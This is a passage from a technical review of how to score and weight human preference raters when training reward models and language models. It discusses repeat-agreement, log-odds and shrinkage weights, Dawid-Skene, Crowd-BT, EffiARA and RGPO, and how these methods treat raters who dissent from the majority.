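Some of the inconsistency may have been improvement. Raters kept only 41 percent of their "liking" labels in the second round, compared with 75 percent for "door-in-the-face", the trick of making an outrageous request first so that the real one seems modest. They often replaced "liking" with the more specific "labeling". Markiewicz and colleagues interpret such changes as learning and point out that a person who changed nothing could not have improved. Lowering a rater's weight for every change would therefore also penalize raters who learn.

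To check, they taught language models the task with either the first or the second set of labels. With 30 labeled dialogues as examples, the model's overlap with the correct techniques was 0.521 using the first set and 0.536 using the second. A smaller model trained on the labels scored 0.268 with the first set and 0.275 with the second. These gains are small, and the "correct" techniques came from the same 25 people's labels for the dialogues in between. The second set may have produced better scores partly because it reflected habits the raters had settled into by then.

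### Lawyers and planted quality levels

In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) set the intended quality of each answer before anyone rated it. For each of 30 legal tasks, they instructed a chatbot to write answers at three levels, "excellent", "good" and "intermediate". The instructions varied six qualities together, including depth, precision and completeness. Then 51 practicing lawyers compared the answers in pairs, with no ties allowed.

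Individual choices matched the intended order 66.9 percent of the time, but when the researchers combined the choices on each task, the rankings had an average correlation of 0.908 with the intended order. Independent errors cancel out when enough people judge the same pair, so a developer with many raters per pair gains less from finding the most reliable ones. Most preference datasets have few labels per pair, but a reward model can also average out some errors across similar pairs.

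The more experienced lawyers did worse by this standard. Lawyers with 4 to 7 years of practice matched the planted order 74.3 percent of the time, while those with at least 20 years matched it 55.7 percent of the time. The second group had just seven members, so the exact figure is uncertain. The senior lawyers may have been careless, or they may have had good reasons to reject the order.

One possible reason is length. The longer answer was the supposedly better one in 99.3 percent of comparisons, so a rater who always picked the longer answer without reading would have scored far above every group of lawyers.

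Yang and colleagues noticed the problem and ran a second test. They had the chatbot rewrite the lower-quality answer to be longer than the excellent one, and 12 of the lawyers judged 300 such pairs. The lawyers chose the excellent answer 43.7 percent of the time, down from 70.3 percent in the first test. A rater who always picks the longer answer would have chosen the excellent answer about 99 percent of the time in the first test and never in the second. If being longer helps an answer as much as being shorter hurts it, length accounts for about two thirds of the margin above 50 percent in the first test. The extra words may have contained useful analysis, so favoring longer answers need not be a bias.

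The researchers did not score individual lawyers for consistency, but their design makes it possible to detect inconsistent choices. Each lawyer compared all three pairs among the same three answers, so her choices could form a cycle. The 1,530 choices contain 510 of these triples, an average of ten per lawyer. That is too few to score an individual lawyer, but enough to test whether triples without cycles were more accurate.

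Favoring consistent judgments would probably improve the labels. If each choice had an independent 66.9 percent chance of matching the planted order, about 22 percent of triples would form cycles. Discarding these would remove more than a fifth of the data and raise the share of matching labels by about three points, to 70.1 percent. For lawyers who guessed, the gain would be zero, because transitive orders and cycles would both match the planted order on half the pairs on average. Transitive choices, like coherent probabilities, are a sign of quality only if people tend to know the answer.

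### Formats that produce more consistent labels

Hui and Berberich's search study seems at first to link transitivity with quality. Online workers' choices were more transitive when they had to pick a winner than when ties were allowed, and they also agreed better with trained judges (a kappa of 0.530 compared with 0.419). Agreement was lowest, at 0.282, when workers graded documents one at a time.

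This comparison is between ways of asking rather than between raters, and it depends on an assumption about ties. The trained judges had given both documents the same grade in 216 of the 792 pairs, and workers who had to pick one document could not match those judgments. Hui and Berberich therefore assumed that half of the forced choices on these pairs were correct. Counting them all as wrong lowers kappa for forced choices to 0.358, below the kappa for choices that allowed ties.

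On the pairs that the trained judges did rank, forced choices were right 81 percent of the time. Workers who could declare a tie did so on almost a third of these pairs, but when they picked a side, they were right 90 percent of the time. Letting people abstain on close calls improved the labels they did give, even though it made the data look much less transitive. The close calls still contained some information. If the workers had guessed at random on the pairs they called ties, they would have been right on 77 percent of all the pairs, four points below the forced choices.

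The workers' majority votes showed that the trained judges, whose grades served as the standard, had apparently graded about 20 documents wrongly. For example, the judges had rated a document about the history of the internet as highly relevant to a search about viewing one's own internet history.

The time that raters take is not a good substitute for a consistency score, because raters can be quick through carelessness or practice and slow through care or confusion. In the search study, workers spent about 34 seconds on a forced choice and 32 on a choice with ties, a difference that was not significant. They spent most of that time reading and only about two seconds choosing. Among the lawyers, the slower half of the evaluations matched the planted order 70.8 percent of the time and the faster half 64.9 percent. But Markiewicz and colleagues found that raters got faster as they gained experience,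 from 6.6 minutes per dialogue to 5.9.

### Raters who are consistently wrong

Several kinds of preference rater resemble the forecasters who answered 0.50 throughout. Some use a shortcut instead of judging, and others judge carefully by the wrong standard. The table shows how they would do on four tests. The figures for the first three raters follow from their rules if the developer assigns responses to sides at random. The entries for the others are predictions.

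| What the rater does | Repeats her choice, same sides | Repeats her choice, sides swapped | Triples that form cycles | Misses an error planted near the end of the longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flips a coin | 50% | 50% | 25% | Half the time |
| Always clicks left | 100% | 0% | 25% | Half the time |
| Always picks the longer answer | 100% | 100% | 0% | Always |
| Reads only the opening | Usually | Usually | Few | Often |
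| Pastes a chatbot's verdict | Usually | Usually | Few | Rarely, if the chatbot is good |
| Misunderstands "helpful" | Usually | Usually | Few | Rarely |

*Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) found no overall tendency among 300 preference raters to choose the first or the second answer. But people who always click left and people who always click right could cancel out in such an average, so it is no substitute for swapping the sides.

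The same study shows why a planted error should come late in an answer. To record what raters read, the researchers blurred the text so that raters had to move the mouse over it to see it. Raters seldom skipped words at the beginning of an answer but skipped more as it went on, especially in the answer they rejected. A rater who stops reading early will probably do so again when she sees the pair again, so she can repeat her choice without ever seeing a mistake in the last paragraph. Raters who agreed with each other had read 58 percent of the words and those who disagreed had read 57 percent, so agreement between raters would not reveal the habit either.

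Raters who paste a chatbot's verdicts are the hardest to catch, because their labels may look excellent. Yang and colleagues had eight language models judge legal answers in pairs. Claude Opus 4.8 matched the planted order 89.0 percent of the time, compared with 66.9 percent for the lawyers, although GPT-5.4 matched it only 59.9 percent of the time. A lawyer who secretly passed on Claude's verdicts would have seemed one of the best in the study. Those labels might be useful to a developer who only wants to know which answer is correct, but they are worthless to one who is paying for human opinions and could have asked the chatbot directly. Records of what raters read are a more promising check than any consistency test, because a rater who never uncovers the text cannot have judged it.

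A rater who misunderstands the question may still read every word and pass every test. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing raters about how they interpret the criteria. A rater who thinks "helpful" means "comforting" would reveal this when explaining a few choices.

### From questions of fact to questions of value

Coherence is a sign of knowledge because true answers are always coherent with one another, and people who know the truth all give the same answers. Questions of value have no such shared answers. If one rater always prefers short responses and another always prefers long ones, both are consistent, but their consistency does not show which preference a chatbot should follow.

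Consistency says more if the standard is the rater's own view. By definition, a rater gives what Gordon and colleagues call her "primary label", the choice she would make most often, at least half the time on every pair. With a repeat-agreement of $A$, the share of her labels that match her primary labels, $Q_{\text{own}}$, then has a floor as well as a ceiling:

$$A \;\le\; Q_{\text{own}} \;\le\; \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\sqrt{2A-1}}{2}$$

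A rater who repeats 68 percent of her choices gives her own primary label, the one she chooses most often, between 68 and 80 percent of the time. At a repeat-agreement of 90 percent, the range is 90 to 95 percent. By this standard, more consistent raters do give better labels, apart from small overlaps between the ranges, whether or not anyone shares their views. But a primary label is not necessarily a considered choice, since a rater who always picks the longer answer without reading matches her primary label every time.

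Most preference labels mix fact and value. A rater comparing two recipes may notice that one gives the wrong oven temperature and also prefer the other's friendlier tone. Consistency can be a sign of knowledge or care on the factual part, as it was for the forecasters, but that does not justify giving the rater's preference about tone more weight. The forecasting results suggest that consistency carries over only between questions that need the same skill, so a developer would do better to score raters separately for each kind of request, if there are enough repeated comparisons.

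Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing the less consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6 percent of requests. Without a standard of correctness, one cannot tell whether the new verdicts were better. They also leave open whether filtering or weighting raters by consistency improves a reward model.

Researchers could test whether weighting raters by consistency helps by training three reward models on the same labels: one with equal weights, one with weights based on each rater's consistency, and one with those same weights shuffled among the raters. Comparing the last two would show whether any gain came from consistency or just from unequal weighting. The researchers could score all three models on new pairs with checkable answers. For matters of taste, they could use choices that a fresh group of raters had made twice, a week apart, and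 report the results for dissenting raters separately.

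## Turning a consistency score into a weight

Once every rater has a consistency score, the developer has to decide how much the scores should affect training. Weighting helps a great deal when some raters are guessing. When raters differ only moderately in consistency, even perfect weights barely improve on equal ones, and weights based on a few repeated judgments can be slightly worse than equal weights.

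### Thresholds, proportional weights and log-odds

The simplest rule is to exclude every rater below a threshold, such as 75 percent repeat-agreement. This makes sense if raters fall into a good group and a bad group. Ghafouri and colleagues found no such division in PluriHarms, where inconsistency varied smoothly from one rater to the next. With raters like these, a 75 percent threshold excludes someone at 74 percent and gives full weight to someone at 76 percent, even though the two are almost equally consistent.

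Ghafouri and colleagues also suggest weights that rise with the score, in a straight line or along an S-shaped curve. A rater who flips a coin has a repeat-agreement of 50 percent. Using repeat-agreement as the weight would therefore give her half the influence of a perfectly consistent rater. A better weight would be zero at 50 percent repeat-agreement.

The third option is to weight each rater by the logarithm of her odds of being right, which is the best rule for combining votes under certain assumptions.

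Whichever rule the developer chooses, the weight enters training in the same way. It multiplies the loss on each of the rater's labels:

$$L = -\frac{\sum_j w_{a(j)} \ln \sigma\left(s_j^{+} - s_j^{-}\right)}{\sum_j w_{a(j)}}$$

Here $s_j^{+}$ and $s_j^{-}$ are the reward model's scores for the chosen and rejected answers in comparison $j$, and $w_{a(j)}$ is the weight of the rater who judged it. A label with weight 2 counts twice as much in training as one with weight 1. Dividing by the total weight means only the ratios between weights matter.

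### Deriving the log-odds weight

Suppose one answer in each pair is better, and that A and B are equally likely to be the better one before anyone judges them. A rater who is right with probability $q$ is $q/(1-q)$ times as likely to choose A when A is better as when B is. When several raters judge the pair independently, these ratios multiply, so their logarithms add. The best verdict therefore gives each rater's vote a weight of $\ln(q/(1-q))$ and picks the answer with the larger total. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2013) credits this result to a 1982 paper by Nitzan and Paroush.

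The developer does not know $q$ but can work it out from the rater's repeat-agreement $r$. If her two judgments of a pair are independent, then, as before,

$$r = q^2 + (1-q)^2, \quad\text{so}\quad q = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2r-1}}{2}$$

A rater with $r$ = 0.82 has $q$ = 0.9 and a weight of ln 9, or 2.20. A rater with $r$ = 0.58 has $q$ = 0.7 and a weight of ln(7/3), or 0.85. One rater of the first kind therefore outvotes two of the second, whose weights add up to 1.69, but not three. If the more consistent rater chooses A and two less consistent raters choose B, A is the better answer 62 percent of the time.

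### How much the choice of rule matters

Li and Yu (2014), in *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing*, derived an upper limit on the error rate of a weighted vote. For choices between two options, the limit falls as this quantity rises:

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i(2q_i - 1)\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The weights that maximize it are proportional to $2q-1$, which equals $\sqrt{2r-1}$. They also closely approximate log-odds when $q$ is near one half.

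The quantity grows in proportion to the number of raters, so we can use it to compare the rules. The table assumes that half the raters have $r$ = 0.82 and half have $r$ = 0.58. The last column gives the number of equally weighted labels worth as much as 100 weighted ones.

| Rule | Weight at $r$ = 0.82 | Weight at $r$ = 0.58 | Value of 100 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 1 | 1 | 100 |
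| Exclude below 0.75 | 1 | 0 | 89 |
| $r$ | 0.82 | 0.58 | 109 |
| $2r-1$ | 0.64 | 0.16 | 106 |
| $2q-1$ | 0.80 | 0.40 | 111 |
| Log-odds | 2.20 | 0.85 | 110 |

The graded rules differ little from one another, but excluding the less consistent raters is worse than weighting everyone equally, because those raters are still right 70 percent of the time. Exclusion is the right choice for raters who answer at random. If they made up half the pool and the rest had $r$ = 0.82, removing them would double the value of the data.

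The gain from weighting shrinks quickly as raters become more alike. In the pool imagined earlier, where true repeat-agreement averaged 90 percent with a standard deviation of 5 points, perfect weights would help only as much as collecting 0.4 percent more labels. A developer who spent 5 percent of the budget on repeats to calculate those weights would lose more than they gained. The repeats would be worthwhile only if they also caught the occasional rater who was guessing, or revealed pairs and instructions that needed fixing.

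These figures come from voting theory. They should hold roughly for a reward model when the answers in a pair are close in quality, because each label then has nearly the same effect on the scores.

### What the formula assumes

The derivation requires a right answer that all raters share. If two raters have stable but opposite tastes, each has a repeat-agreement of 100 percent and an infinite weight, and the formula gives no basis for choosing between them. It also gives infinite weight to a rater who always picks the longer answer without reading.

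Raters' errors must also be independent of one another. If several raters share a bias toward confident-sounding answers, their agreement is weaker evidence than the sum of their weights implies.

The formula also assumes that $q$ is above one half. A rater who is wrong 90 percent of the time repeats herself as often as one who is right 90 percent of the time, so repeats would give both a weight of 2.20. The correct weight for the first is −2.20 because, as *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) points out, one can reverse a reliably wrong answer. A few pairs with known answers would be enough to distinguish the two raters.

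The assumption that $q$ is the same on every pair is easier to overlook. Suppose instead that a rater is always right on the pairs she reads, but guesses both times on the others. This is the model of Liu and colleagues with no instability, and it makes her accuracy equal to her repeat-agreement. The raters with $r$ = 0.82 and $r$ = 0.58 would then be right 82 and 58 percent of the time, and their log-odds weights would be 1.52 and 0.32. The first rater would count for nearly five times as much as the second, rather than 2.6 times. Repeat-agreement alone is not enough to determine which model is correct.

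### Small samples and shrinkage

With 20 repeats, the standard errors of the two raters' scores are about 0.09 and 0.11. The true difference of 0.24 is only 1.7 times its standard error, so the developer can hardly tell the raters apart. Separating them with a 5 percent risk of error each way would take about 36 repeats, by the earlier sample-size calculation for repeats.

The weights are even less stable than the scores. The less consistent rater has a 31 percent chance of matching on 10 pairs or fewer, which gives her no weight. The more consistent one has a 2 percent chance of matching on all 20, which gives her infinite weight. A rater whose true match rate is 90 percent has a 12 percent chance of matching on all 20.

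The usual remedy is to shrink each score toward the average of the pool. If a rater matches on $k$ of $n$ repeats and the pool average is $\bar{r}$, her adjusted score is

$$\tilde{r} = \frac{k + n_0\bar{r}}{n + n_0}, \qquad n_0 = \frac{\bar{r}(1-\bar{r})}{\tau^2} - 1$$

where $\tau$ is the standard deviation of raters' true rates. The adjustment amounts to giving every rater $n_0$ imaginary repeats at the average rate. If raters really do differ a lot, $n_0$ is small and the scores barely move. The developer has to estimate $\tau$ by subtracting the variance expected from chance from the variance of the observed scores.

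Suppose the pool average is 0.70 and $\tau$ is 0.10, so that $n_0$ is 20. The two raters match on 16 and 12 of their 20 repeats, about as many as expected. Their raw scores of 0.80 and 0.60 give weights of 2.06 and 0.96, so the first rater narrowly outvotes two raters like the second. Shrinkage moves the scores halfway to the average, to 0.75 and 0.65. The weights become 1.76 and 1.23, and two raters like the second now outvote the first. A perfect score would shrink to 0.85 and get a weight of 2.42 instead of an infinite one.

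Berend and Kontorovich tested a version of this for experts whose past answers can be checked. They simulated votes among five experts whose accuracy could be anything from 0 to 100 percent. Shrunken log-odds weights did best at every sample size. Raw log-odds weights needed about 60 checks per expert before they beat the simpler weights proportional to $q - 1/2$. This result favors proportional weights over log-odds when there are few repeats and the developer does not want to shrink the scores.

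Even proportional weights can make results worse if the raters are similarly consistent. In the pool with an average of 90 percent and a standard deviation of 5 points, proportional weights based on unshrunken scores from 20 repeats would be slightly worse than equal weights, because they would reflect noise more than real differences between raters.

### EffiARA: mixing self-agreement with agreement with others

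EffiARA is a free software package that assigns work to raters, scores their reliability, and uses the scores as training weights. Cook, Grimshaw and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Annotator Reliability Assessment and Sample Weighting for Knowledge-Based Misinformation Detection*, introduced the method, and Cook, Vasilakes and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Annotator Reliability Assessment with EffiARA*, describe the package. Each rater judges some items twice and shares others with four fellow raters. Her reliability is

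$$R_i = \lambda\, a_{ii} + (1-\lambda)\,\frac{1}{4}\sum_{j} R_j\, a_{ij}$$

where $a_{ii}$ is her agreement with herself and $a_{ij}$ is her agreement with rater $j$, both measured by Krippendorff's alpha. The parameter $\lambda$ sets the mix. At 1, only self-agreement counts, and at 0, only agreement with others does. Every rater starts with a reliability of 1. The software then applies the formula repeatedly, rescaling the scores each time so that they average 1, until they stop changing.

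The choice of $\lambda$ matters for a rater who disagrees with the others. If she always repeats her own choices and always contradicts theirs, her alpha is about 1 for self-consistency and about −1 for agreement with the others. At $\lambda$ = 0.5 these cancel, and she scores about the same as a rater who chooses at random.

The 2024 study tested the method on misinformation rather than preferences. Six computer science students judged whether posts on X repeated known false claims about the war in Ukraine, and judged 120 of the posts again after two weeks. The researchers then trained two language models to detect misinformation, using either hard labels, which record only the rater's choice, or soft labels, which also reflect the rater's confidence. The table gives the F1 scores, averaged over the two classes.

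| Weights | BERT, hard labels | BERT, soft labels | Llama, hard labels | Llama, soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.699 | 0.691 | 0.738 | 0.730 |
| Agreement with others | 0.698 | 0.728 | 0.726 | 0.724 |
| Self-agreement | 0.690 | 0.722 | 0.751 | 0.732 |
| Both, $\lambda$ = 0.5 | 0.677 | 0.740 | 0.726 | 0.756 |

Cook and colleagues emphasize that the mixed weights with soft labels gave both models their best results. They report that BERT's improvement from 0.699 to 0.740 was statistically significant (p = 0.008), while Llama's, from 0.738 to 0.756, was not (p = 0.675). But both comparisons change the type of label as well as the weights. With hard labels, the mixed weights did worse than equal weights for both models.

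The mixed weights could also hardly have made much difference, because they ranged only from 0.959 to 1.038. The range was narrow because the two kinds of agreement nearly cancelled out. The student who agreed most with the others was the least consistent with herself, and the one who agreed least was the most consistent. Across the six students, the correlation between the two scores was about −0.95. Six people are too few to establish a general rule, but the result shows that a rater can score high on one kind of agreement and low on the other.

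Chance probably explains much of the pattern in the table. Scores varied considerably between the five rounds of testing, and each round included only about 16 posts labeled as misinformation. The study also tested only on posts where two students had confidently agreed, so it measured label quality partly by agreement with others.

The 2025 paper adds a second case, in which a project on Chinese news replaced a low-scoring rater and average agreement between raters rose from 0.396 to 0.465. This increase is largely to be expected, because raters who agree with others score higher, and it does not show that the labels became more accurate.

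### Weighting the comparison instead of the rater

A rater's weight applies to all her labels, but much of the inconsistency may come from the material she rates. When Ghafouri and colleagues modeled inconsistency in PluriHarms, the theme of the request accounted for about half of the variance and the rater for only about a tenth. This probably overstates the theme's role, because their measure is higher for themes that mix mild and severe requests. Still, weighting raters would address only a small part of the variation.

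One proposal is to score each item by the share of raters who repeat their judgment of it, then review or remove items with low scores. Having five raters each judge a pair twice takes ten labels, which is reasonable for a test set that a developer will use for years but not for most training data. Close calls should stay in the data despite their low scores, because they teach the reward model that the two answers are nearly equal.

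Another approach needs no repeats at all. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, give every label its own weight $w$ between 0 and 1. If the model thinks the rater's choice is correct with probability $p$, the chance of seeing that label is

$$wp + (1-w)(1-p)$$

At $w$ = 1 the method uses the label as given, at 0.5 it ignores it, and at 0 it reverses it. Training begins with ordinary DPO. The method then lowers the weights of labels that the model strongly contradicts, trains again, and repeats. As the share of flipped labels rose from 10 to 30 percent, the resulting language model did not get worse, and it beat one trained by ordinary DPO on clean labels.

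The method cannot identify flipped labels on close calls, and Luo and colleagues prove that no method can do so from one label per pair. If flipped labels are as common as correct ones, the chance of misclassifying a label is at least $1/(1+e^{|d|})$, even when the true score gap $d$ is known. This minimum is 45 percent for a gap of 0.2 and 2 percent for a gap of 4. Repeated comparisons, by contrast, show that a rater is wavering even when the model scores the two answers about equally.

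Weights of this kind take little extra work and suit accidental mistakes on clear pairs, but they are dangerous where tastes differ. A model trained mostly on people who like long answers will confidently mispredict the choices of a rater who likes short ones, and the method may reverse her labels one by one. Weighting raters by self-agreement would not change her labels.

The formula also works with one fixed $w$ per rater and, unlike multiplying the loss by a weight, it reduces the influence of a reliable rater's occasional slips. Suppose a rater with $w$ = 0.9 presses the wrong button on an obvious pair, and the model gives her choice a 2 percent chance of being correct. In the ordinary loss, the gradient on the score gap has a magnitude of 0.98, and a high rater weight makes it even larger. With the formula, the magnitude is only about 0.13, because the label is more likely to be a slip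 than a real preference.

Developers can also combine both kinds of weight. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) scores raters, adds up the scores on each side of a comparison, and reduces the influence of comparisons where the two sides are nearly equal. Reducing their influence makes sense if the split comes from rater error, but if it comes from differences in taste, the model loses evidence that people disagree.

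### Asking again and allowing "unsure"

A developer can buy better labels instead of weighting the existing ones. Suppose a rater has a 70 percent chance of being right each time she judges a pair, independent of her earlier judgments. Taking the majority of three judgments raises her accuracy to 78 percent. The third is needed only when the first two differ, so this takes an average of 2.42 labels per pair. If she makes the same mistake every time she judges a pair, asking her again doesn't help, and the money is better spent on a different rater.

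*Crowdsourcing with Unsure Option* (Ding and Zhou, 2016) shows that the number of votes needed for a reliable verdict grows roughly as $1/(2\mu-1)^2$, where $\mu$ is raters' average accuracy. Raters who are right 70 percent of the time therefore need about four times as many votes as raters who are right 90 percent of the time. The extra votes are worth collecting when a single verdict matters, as in a test set or a safety case. For ordinary training data, it is usually better to collect new pairs, because they cover more kinds of request.

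An "unsure" button lets raters flag a pair they are wavering on instead of guessing. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend one and advise against penalizing raters who use it. In the search study by Hui and Berberich, workers who could declare a tie were right more often when they picked a side. "Unsure" should be a separate option from "about the same", because a developer should leave out a pair that the rater could not judge but can train on a tie as half a win for each answer, which pulls the answers' scores closer together.

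The button costs money too, because the developer pays for answers that contain no label. Ding and Zhou show that it saves money overall if raters vary widely in accuracy and the confident ones tend to be right. In their simulations, the button saved the most when raters varied most. If everyone is unsure about the same pairs, the developer mostly pays for answers without labels.

To keep raters honest, Ding and Zhou propose paying 1 for a label that matches the group's verdict, 0 for one that does not, and a fixed amount in between for "unsure". If that amount is 0.75, a rater should choose a side only when she is more than 75 percent sure of matching the group. Using this scheme for preferences would be a mistake, because a rater who firmly disagrees with the group would earn the most by always pressing "unsure", and her opinions would disappear from the data. The developer could instead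 pay 1 when a label matches the rater's own judgment of the same pair a week later. She would then choose a side whenever she expected to make the same choice again, whatever the others thought. The developer would still need planted errors to catch raters who take shortcuts.

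## Weights based on agreement with other raters, and what they do to dissenters

Most methods for scoring a rater's reliability compare her labels with other raters' labels rather than with her own repeat labels for the same pairs, even when researchers call the result "consistency." This is because many datasets contain several raters' labels for each pair, but few contain repeat labels from the same rater.

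Agreement with other raters is a good guide to accuracy when a question has one right answer and most raters can find it. When tastes differ, though, weighting by agreement penalizes careful dissenters, and some methods even count a dissenter's choices as votes for the answers she rejected.

### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

The standard method comes from medicine. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, wanted to estimate how often each observer makes mistakes in compiling patients' records when nobody knows the true answers. For preference labels, the simplest version of their method has four steps:

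1. Guess which answer in each pair is better, usually by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as true and calculate how often each rater picked the better answer.
3. Weight each rater by the log-odds of that accuracy and work out new probabilities for which answer is better.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

If $q_j$ is rater $j$'s estimated accuracy, and $v_{ij}$ is 1 when she picks A in pair $i$ and −1 when she picks B, step 3 is

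$$P(\text{A is better in pair } i) = \sigma\left(\sum_j v_{ij}\ln\frac{q_j}{1-q_j}\right)$$

In later rounds, step 2 gives partial credit. If A is better with probability 0.85, a rater who chose A gets 0.85 of a correct answer. *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (2026) describes the method as a way to approximate the best possible weighted vote without an answer key.

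Suppose four raters choose the longer answer 90 percent of the time, and a fifth chooses the shorter one 90 percent of the time. The majority vote nearly always favors the longer answer. In the first round, each of the four agrees with the majority on about 90 percent of pairs and so gets a weight of 2.22, while the dissenter agrees on about 15 percent and gets −1.76.

When the other four raters split two against two on a pair and the dissenter picks the shorter answer, a simple count favors the shorter answer by three votes to two. But in the weighted vote the four cancel out, and the dissenter's negative weight makes her choice evidence for the longer answer, which gets an 85 percent probability of being better. After more rounds, the estimated accuracies settle at about 90 percent for the four and 10 percent for the dissenter, with weights of 2.20 and −2.20.

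All five raters are equally consistent with themselves, so log-odds weights computed from their repeated judgments would be 2.20 for each. Weighting by agreement with other raters treats the dissenter's labels as equally informative, but gives them a negative weight, so each label counts as evidence for the option the dissenter rejected.

### Rater weights inside the Bradley–Terry model

Dawid and Skene's method estimates the better answer for each pair separately. A developer who wants scores for the answers can build rater reliability into the Bradley–Terry model instead. Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, did this with a model called Crowd-BT. If $p$ is the ordinary Bradley–Terry chance that A beats B, the chance that rater $k$ picks A is

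$$\eta_k\, p + (1-\eta_k)(1-p)$$

Here $\eta_k$ is the rater's quality, which is near 1 for a reliable rater, near 0.5 for someone who guesses, and near 0 for someone who usually picks the wrong answer. Chen and colleagues call raters near 0 malicious or poorly informed, and the model automatically reverses their labels. Luo and colleagues use this formula with a separate weight for each label.

Chen and colleagues tested Crowd-BT on reading difficulty. 624 raters on an online platform compared passages from 491 documents and said which was harder to read. Crowd-BT put 69.8 percent of document pairs in the right order, against 68.2 percent for the ordinary model. It also estimated that about half the raters were perfect, which is hard to believe, since they had given about 20 labels each. Reversing labels makes sense for this task, because a rater who keeps choosing the easier passage has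 probably misread the question.

Another approach gives each rater a precision, $\gamma_k$, which multiplies the score gap:

$$P(\text{rater } k \text{ picks A}) = \sigma\big(\gamma_k(s_A - s_B)\big)$$

A rater with high precision nearly always picks the answer with the higher score, and one with a precision near zero picks almost at random. Xie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-Centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees*, require each rater's precision, $\gamma_k$, to be positive, so their model can shrink a dissenter's influence almost to nothing but can't reverse it. They say the model is meant for judgments with a shared target, such as how hard a delivery route is, and not for satisfying individual preferences.

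*Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) assumes that on each comparison a rater either follows the shared scores or chooses at random. A rater who consistently disagrees with those scores does neither, so the model's closest fit is to treat all her choices as random.

The table shows what these models would do with the five raters above, plus a coin flipper. The values in the last four rows are scaled so that a majority rater gets 1. The signed-trust model is a version of the precision model that allows negative values.

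| Score | Majority rater | Dissenter | Coin flipper | Dissenter's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds from repeats | 2.20 | 2.20 | 0 | Count in full |
| Log-odds from Dawid–Skene | 2.20 | −2.20 | 0 | Count backwards |
| Crowd-BT quality | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | Count backwards |
| Signed trust | 1 | −1 | 0 | Count backwards |
| Positive precision | 1 | Near 0 | Near 0 | Hardly count |
| Follow the scores or guess | 1 | 0 | 0 | Do not count |

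Reliability scores of this kind are easy to mistake for measured accuracy. *E$^3$mo-Bench* (2026), which collects comparisons of emotion, describes its reliability coefficient as a model estimate for a particular task, not an independent measure of a rater's accuracy.

### Why the majority counts as right

The five raters' labels don't show that the longer answers are better. They fit the opposite explanation equally well, in which the shorter answer is better in every pair, the dissenter is right 90 percent of the time, and the other four are wrong 90 percent of the time. Because it starts from a majority vote, Dawid and Skene's method infers that the longer answers are better.

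Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, studied this ambiguity with signed trust. They simulated raters who compared sequences of behavior and either followed an intended goal or opposed it. With three raters for the goal and one against, their method recovered the goal in all 200 runs. With one for and three against, it never recovered it and learned the opposite goal instead. In a larger test with ten raters, the result changed sharply at the point where the two sides were equal. The researchers accurately describe this as "a majority rule rather than a correctness guarantee". They also call the opposing raters adversarial, but the method can identify only who is in the minority.

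They then varied how often the fourth rater opposed the other three. If she always opposed them, the method reversed her labels. If she opposed them only some of the time, it mostly ignored her. Log-odds weights follow a similar pattern. A dissenter who picks the shorter answer 60 percent of the time gets a weight of −0.41, while one who picks it 90 percent of the time gets −2.20. Under these methods, the more consistently a rater dissents, the more her labels count against the answers she prefers.

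If the comparisons have right answers, knowing a few of them can show which side is right. In one of Chen and colleagues' simulations, raters were correct only a third of the time on average. Crowd-BT put 10.9 percent of pairs in the right order when its starting estimates treated every rater as reliable, and 89.7 percent when those estimates came from each rater's accuracy on five pairs with known answers.

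For chatbot answers, the known pairs could be ones where one answer contains a planted error. A rater who prefers short answers will still reject an obvious mistake, but a rater who misread the instructions and always picks the worse answer will choose it. Planted errors can't show whether short answers are better than long ones, because that question has no known correct answer.

### Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization

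Researchers have applied Dawid and Skene's method to training language models. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, by Huang, Zong and co-authors (July 2026), describes a two-stage method called Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO).

In the first stage, raters vote for A, B or a tie. RGPO assumes that every pair has a true preference, which may be a tie, and estimates how often each rater gives each kind of vote for each kind of true preference. A rater's reliability is the average of three of these estimates: how often they vote correctly when the true preference is A, when it is B and when it is a tie. RGPO then assigns each pair its most probable true preference and discards the ties, because DPO needs a winner.

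In the second stage, RGPO weights the remaining pairs by how much reliable raters agree on them. The researchers call this a consistency weight, although it measures agreement between raters. The weight depends on the entropy of the vote, a measure of how evenly it splits. With the researchers' preferred scaling and equally reliable raters, a pair with a unanimous vote has a weight of 0.88 and a pair with a three-to-two vote has a weight of 0.51, so the unanimous pair counts only about 1.7 times as much.

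If a dissenter consistently votes for B when the other raters favor A, the first stage treats her vote for B as evidence for A. Her reliability score is also close to zero, compared with one third for a rater who votes at random, so the second stage gives her votes almost no weight.

A rater who matched every clear preference but never declared a tie would score only 67 percent, because she would always get the third entry wrong. The average scores in the study were 65 and 62 percent, so they may partly reflect how often raters use the tie option.

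RGPO can unfairly penalize a rater who gets many ambiguous pairs, although the researchers say it does not. The model assumes that each rater's error rates are the same on easy and hard pairs. When A and B are equally likely to be better, a rater gets half credit for either choice, which lowers the score of anyone who usually earns more than that.

Huang and co-authors tested RGPO on MultiPref (10,461 comparisons by 227 raters) and part of HelpSteer2 (11,824 comparisons). They trained two small language models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, with DPO and two of its variants, SimPO and IPO. They evaluated the models on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, in which an AI judge compares a model's answers with those of an older GPT-4 model. The table shows the results for DPO. The AlpacaEval figures correct for the judge's preference for long answers.

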